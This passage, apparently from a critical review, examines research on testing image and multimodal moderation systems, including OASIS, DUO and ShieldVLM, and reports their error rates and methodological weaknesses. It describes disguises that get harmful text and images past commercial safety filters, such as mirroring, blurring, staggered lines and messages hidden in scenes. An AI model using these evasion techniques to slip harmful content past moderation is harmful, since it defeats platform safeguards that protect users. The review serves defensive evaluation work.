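*ShieldVLM* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later supplied the check that DUO lacked. The researchers collected 2,100 pairs of a picture and a text that are each acceptable alone but harmful together. In one example, the text is about telling jokes and the picture shows people in mourning. For most pairs, GPT-4o invented a harmful scenario and divided it between a text and a description for an image generator. It then checked the parts separately and together, and revised the pair until both checks succeeded. People reviewed the results.

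OpenAI's moderation service did no better than chance on these pairs. Half of the test cases were harmful, but the service flagged almost nothing, so it was 50.12% accurate on statements like those on social media and 50% on questions to a chatbot. It was 81.16% accurate on statements whose harm was explicit. Some of the gap may arise because the collection includes misinformation and immoral behaviour, which a general moderation service may not screen for.

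Cui and colleagues also trained a model, ShieldVLM, to reason about the two parts before giving a verdict. It was 89.05% accurate on statements and 91.19% on questions. But its harmful training examples came from the new collection and its harmless ones from older collections, so it may partly have learned to recognise the source. A version they trained without the reasoning did almost as well on the new pairs, averaging 84.21% against 85.01%, and they suspect it had picked up superficial patterns.

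Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) used only images in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*. On the forum that bans praise of pineapple pizza, this would mean posting separate photographs of a pineapple, a pizza and a smiling face. They collected 1,434 harmful sets of images and as many harmless ones, and tested on 287 of each. Commercial services accept one image at a time, so the researchers joined each set into a single picture for them.

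| System | Harmful sets caught | Harmless sets passed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 16.4% | 96.5% |
| Baidu | 22.0% | 96.5% |
| Alibaba | 10.5% | 95.1% |
| Tencent | 30.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4, images joined | 58.5% | 89.9% |
| GPT-5.4, separate images | 75.6% | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, separate images | 94.1% | 67.2% |
| MiShield-8B, trained for this task | 92.0% | 90.2% |

Joining the images lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 17 percentage points, but GPT-5.4 still caught nearly twice as many harmful sets in this form as the best commercial service. Tencent caught 30% of harmful sets but also flagged 17% of harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.6 caught nearly all the harmful sets, partly because it was too ready to flag sets as harmful. GPT-5.4 interpreted one harmless set, with tickets, cash and handwritten records, as an illicit deal, while Lv and colleagues interpreted it as collectors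 trading. MiShield-8B had the advantage of training on sets from the same collection.

About three and a half years after the DUO test, services from Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba thus still missed most cases of this general kind. But many of these test cases are artificial, and real posts can often be recognised as harmful from their words alone. For *Beyond the Explicit* (2026), Li, Yu and colleagues gathered 7,110 short videos from platforms such as Douyin, Instagram and X. A small model that read only the transcripts told harmful videos from harmless ones with 78.87% accuracy. Qwen3-VL, a general model given both transcripts and video frames, managed 74.32%. It reached 91.07% only when the researchers added descriptions of the tone of voice and background sounds and had the model examine each video in two rounds.

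## What the error rates measure, and whether retraining lowers them

A service that labelled every post acceptable would have an EFR of 100% on every alteration, but that rate would reveal nothing about mirrored letters or split sentences. To guard against this, both tools keep only the seeds that a service flags as typed text. That step checks the text filter but not how the service handles pictures. For ordinary still pictures, the only check in either paper is a small side test.

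### The 97.8% baseline

The 150 images in this side test were split equally between hate, pornography and advertising. The DUO paper reports the same average detection rate as the OASIS paper, 97.8%, although Wang and colleagues ran the DUO study four months earlier and tested Amazon's service instead of Microsoft's.

The DUO figure is hard to reconcile with the services' coverage. According to the same paper, Google detected neither hateful images nor advertisements, Amazon did not detect advertisements, and Tencent did not detect hateful images. If each service missed everything outside its categories, Google could catch at most 50 of the 150 images, Amazon and Tencent 100 each, and Baidu and Alibaba all 150. The five services would then catch at most 73.3% on average. Perhaps the team counted only the categories each service covered, or perhaps some hateful images also contained violence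 or nudity. Neither paper explains the discrepancy, gives a rate for each service, or reports how many of the images contained words.

The two passages are almost word for word the same, and the OASIS paper also cites Amazon's customer list to show that the services it tested are widely used, though OASIS did not test Amazon. The team evidently reused text from the DUO paper and may have reused the measurement with it, which would leave Microsoft without a baseline. Alternatively, the same images may have produced the same average twice.

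This weakens the 97.8% more than the main results. Each commercial service had a very low EFR for at least one OASIS alteration, and DUO's side test with whole sentences in videos serves a similar purpose. A baseline for each service would still have been more useful, and Alecci and colleagues later reported one.

### What the services were built to detect

For Google, the OASIS paper cites the documentation of SafeSearch, a function of the Cloud Vision service. Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* lists five categories: adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy. None covers abusive text, yet Google missed only 2% of the abusive sentences that OASIS put in an unusual font. Microsoft missed only 4%, although its *Learn image moderation concepts* describes scores for just two categories, adult and racy content.

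A later test makes these results look stranger. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, gave several moderation systems 23 pictures that plainly showed hateful words or phrases and 39 that showed hate symbols. The table gives the share that each system flagged:

| System | Hateful words | Hate symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Google SafeSearch | 0% | 15.4% |
| Microsoft, image service cited by OASIS | 0% | 12.8% |
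| Microsoft, newer multimodal service | 21.7% | 43.6% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| Q16, an open research model | 69.6% | 84.6% |

The sample has only 23 pictures, so 21.7% is 5 of them. GPT-4o also flagged every picture, but that means little because Qu and colleagues had used GPT-4o to remove candidates it did not classify as hateful. Even so, a service that flags none of 23 plain slurs is unlikely to be the same system that flagged 98% of abusive sentences in an odd font.

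The most likely explanation is that the OASIS team added a text-reading step. Both companies sell one. Microsoft's *How Content Moderator works* says that reading the text in an image and rating the image take separate calls to the service. The team could have extracted the words with one call and sent them to a text filter, much as its academic model passes Tesseract's output to a classifier. The results fit this explanation, since Google's product did badly when OASIS staggered the lines of a sentence, which would confuse a text reader but has nothing to do with nudity or violence. The abstract also calls the products "textual content moderation software". But the paper doesn't describe a text-reading step for the commercial services or link to code that would show whether the team used one.

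The Google version dates in the two papers don't help either, because they match changes to features other than SafeSearch. The OASIS paper gives 16 December 2022, when Google upgraded landmark and face detection, according to Google Cloud's *Vision release notes*. The DUO paper gives 5 May 2022, when Google temporarily reversed an upgrade to its text reader. The notes list a SafeSearch upgrade in February 2020 and no other until December 2024, so if the teams used SafeSearch, their results probably came from the 2020 model.

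If there was an extra step, the EFRs for Google and Microsoft on abuse measure a combination of products. A customer who used only the image-rating function would have had far less protection, because that function would probably have missed even unaltered abusive sentences. This is less of a problem for DUO's Google results, because DUO tested Google only on pornography, which SafeSearch covers.

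The 2022 and 2023 results describe older versions of Microsoft's and Google's products. Microsoft deprecated Content Moderator in February 2024, plans to shut it down on 15 March 2027, and offers Azure AI Content Safety in its place. The image categories in Microsoft's *Content Safety Service* are hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, so the replacement is at least meant to catch hateful pictures. Google Cloud announced a new SafeSearch model on 19 December 2024 and said it would become the default after 90 days.

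### Fifty pictures per result

All 308 percentages in OASIS's main results table are even, as they would be if each came from 50 test cases, where one picture is 2%. The paper doesn't appear to state the sample size, but a much larger sample would almost certainly have produced some odd percentages.

A rate measured on 50 cases is imprecise. Google's EFR of 6% for scribbled abuse would be 3 misses out of 50, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 16%. For Tencent's 48% on rotated single characters, the interval is about 35% to 61%. Even if all 50 cases were missed, the interval would extend down to about 93%.

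Chance can't plausibly explain the large differences between services. For example, Tencent missed all the abusive sentences with lines drawn through them, while Baidu missed none. But a difference of ten percentage points between two services generally means little.

DUO's video percentages match the seed counts in the paper. For example, Baidu's 71.91% on abuse is 64 out of 89. An ordinary confidence interval calculated from these counts would be too narrow because it treats the test cases as independent, and DUO's cases reuse a small set of words.

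### Harmless posts that a service blocks

The EFR counts only toxic test cases, so a service that flagged everything would have a perfect EFR of 0%, though no platform could use it. Baidu's EFR of 0% for abuse with lines drawn through it might mean that its software reads such text well, or that it flags any text with lines through it, including harmless text.

Most posts are harmless, so a filter that wrongly blocks even a small share of them can affect many posts. Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, of which 1% are toxic. A filter that wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless posts would stop 19,800 a day, nearly twice the number of toxic posts.

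Metamorphic testing could measure this with little extra work. On the forum that bans praise of pineapple pizza, the tester would start with "The shop opens at noon", check that the service accepts the typed sentence, and submit it mirrored, blurred and scribbled over. The label should again stay the same, so any flag is an error. Neither OASIS nor DUO includes such a test.

Another threat to the results is that an alteration might destroy the toxic meaning. The researchers answer this with the human ratings, and for DUO they add that they found few such cases when they inspected the results by hand. They also consider whether the services are good enough and typical enough to be worth testing. In reply, they cite the 97.8% baseline and point out that these are paid products from large companies with many customers. The second point is good evidence about the market for rented services, but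 weak evidence about Facebook or TikTok, which run their own software.

In the OASIS paper, Wang and colleagues also concede that people will invent new disguises. They reply that others can repeat the procedure by studying what people post, writing new metamorphic relations, generating test cases and retraining on the failures. That is a reasonable answer as long as retraining works.

### What retraining achieved

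The OASIS team trained an abuse classifier on about 25,000 labelled tweets, keeping 20% for validation and 20% for the final test. They then collected 1,000 altered pictures that had fooled their system. They retrained the system's text reader, Tesseract, on the pictures paired with the correct words, and the classifier on those words, all labelled toxic.

For DUO, the team retrained two image classifiers, ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer. Each got 100 failed test cases, labelled toxic, on top of its original training images. These are some of the results:

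| System and test | EFR before | EFR after |
|---|---|---|
| OASIS, rotated single characters | 100% | 6% |
| OASIS, unusual font | 100% | 10% |
| OASIS, blurred picture | 100% | 24% |
| OASIS, text among harmless words | 100% | 28% |
| OASIS, mirrored picture | 100% | 36% |
| DUO, ResNet-18 on abuse | 94.1% | 5.7% |
| DUO, ResNet-18 on advertising | 78.8% | 3.6% |
| DUO, Vision Transformer on abuse | 90.6% | 4.8% |
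| DUO, Vision Transformer on advertising | 75.3% | 2.5% |

The average EFR fell from about 84% to 14% across the 20 alterations that the OASIS team reports, which exclude animated pictures. Mirroring remained the hardest. Both papers report that accuracy on the original test set stayed the same, but neither gives the figures.

OASIS describes training a new classifier for this experiment, yet all 20 "before" figures are identical to those it reports elsewhere for HateXplain, the public classifier. Two different models would be very unlikely to produce the same figures for every alteration. Either the team used one model throughout, or the "before" figures come from a different model than the "after" figures, in which case some of the improvement may come from the change of model.

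The unchanged accuracy also doesn't show whether Tesseract, the text reader, became worse at reading ordinary screenshots. OASIS's original test set consists of tweets, which are already text, so it tests only the classifier.

### Learning the disguise instead of the message

All the added examples were toxic, and DUO's pictures share a distinctive layout, with one main object and outlined words of about the same size below it or to its right. A classifier trained on 100 such pictures can therefore learn to flag the layout without reading the words or recognising the object. Its EFR on new DUO pictures would fall sharply, but its accuracy on the original images would hardly change because few of them have that layout.

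Retraining added only 100 pictures, whereas the team drew its original training images from collections of 8,500 memes and about 78,000 advertisements and other pictures. So few extra pictures could easily teach an image classifier to spot a layout, but it would be surprising if they taught it to understand insults that combine a photograph with a caption.

OASIS is less exposed to this shortcut because its classifier receives only words, not the scribbles or odd fonts. But the text reader was trained only on toxic sentences, so it may have learned to expect toxic words and could misread a blurred harmless word as an insult.

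Three further tests would show what the models had learned:

- **Harmless posts with the same alterations.** DUO would make a picture of a Martian with the caption "are friendly", and OASIS would mirror a weather report. If the retrained model flags these too, it has learned the disguise.
- **Alterations missing from the retraining data.** The team could retrain on every alteration except mirroring and then test on mirrored pictures. A large improvement would suggest that the system had become better at reading altered text in general.
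- **New words and sentences.** Neither paper states that the cases used for the second test had different seeds from the 1,000 or 100 used for retraining. With DUO's short word lists, some overlap is almost certain.

Qu and colleagues ran a version of the first test on another kind of disguise. They used an image generator to hide hateful words and symbols in the light and dark areas of ordinary scenes, such as a street or a forest. Someone who squints or steps back can see the message. The disguise resembles OASIS's word cloud, in which small harmless words form large letters. Three annotators judged that 1,571 of the 1,860 generated pictures contained a readable message.

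To train a detector, the researchers combined these with about 1,500 pictures that hid harmless things, such as digits or the word "apple". A model that flagged every picture with something hidden in it would have been right half the time. On pictures kept out of training, their best model was 93.8% accurate and their weakest 62.2%. So retraining can teach a model to separate hateful hidden messages from harmless ones, given examples of both. But the researchers do not say whether the test pictures contained new messages, so the best model may have learned to recognise the particular words and symbols in its training pictures.

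### Undoing the disguise before judging

Customers can't retrain a commercial service, but before submitting a picture they can run it through the kind of clean-up step that Wang and colleagues suggest as future work.

Qu and colleagues tried several such steps on their hidden messages. Blurring the picture and then increasing its contrast worked best. It raised the share of hateful pictures that GPT-4o caught from 3% to 70%, and the share that Q16 caught from 21% to 82%. Blurring removes the fine detail of the street or forest and leaves the large shapes that form the message. But blurring also got 90% of OASIS's abusive sentences past Google, so a step that reveals hidden messages can make other abusive content harder to detect. The gains also cover only hateful pictures, so they don't show how many harmless ones the same step would cause a model to flag.

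Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, therefore examine several versions of each picture. Their system works as follows:

1. It makes seven views of the picture: the original, one with more contrast, one that emphasises edges, three that separate a shape from its background, and one heavily blurred.
2. It makes the same seven views of every entry in a library of known slurs, symbols and harmless shapes.
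3. CLIP, an existing image model, turns each view into a list of numbers, so that the system can measure how similar two views are.
4. A small network decides how much weight each view deserves for this particular picture. The system uses these weights to find the closest library entry and, separately, to judge whether the picture is harmful.

They tested it on Qu and colleagues' pictures and, unlike the OASIS and DUO teams, counted both kinds of error. The system caught 95.9% of the hateful pictures and passed 90.6% of the harmless ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was 93.2%. A version trained on the original view alone reached 79.5%, and one that gave all seven views equal weight reached 89.1%. Simple filters without this training reached about 60% at most, because they exposed more hidden messages but also raised more false alarms.

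Among 1,170 test pictures, the full system missed 41 hateful ones and wrongly flagged 17 harmless ones, or 9.4% of the harmless pictures. All the harmless pictures hid digits, though, so the test doesn't show whether the system would correctly allow a hidden word such as "apple" or "hello". A real platform would see far more harmless pictures than hateful ones, so a 9.4% rate of wrongly flagging them would be too high for automatic blocking. Chen and Soydaner recommend human oversight.

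The rule for combining views also affects the error rate. If a service flagged a picture whenever any one of seven views looked toxic, and each view wrongly flagged 2% of harmless pictures, the service would wrongly flag about 13% of them, assuming the errors were independent. Learned weights avoid this simple rule, but the system still depends on its library. Operators can add a new slur or symbol without retraining the whole system, but someone has to know about it first. Performance fell when Chen and Soydaner tested families of symbols absent from training.
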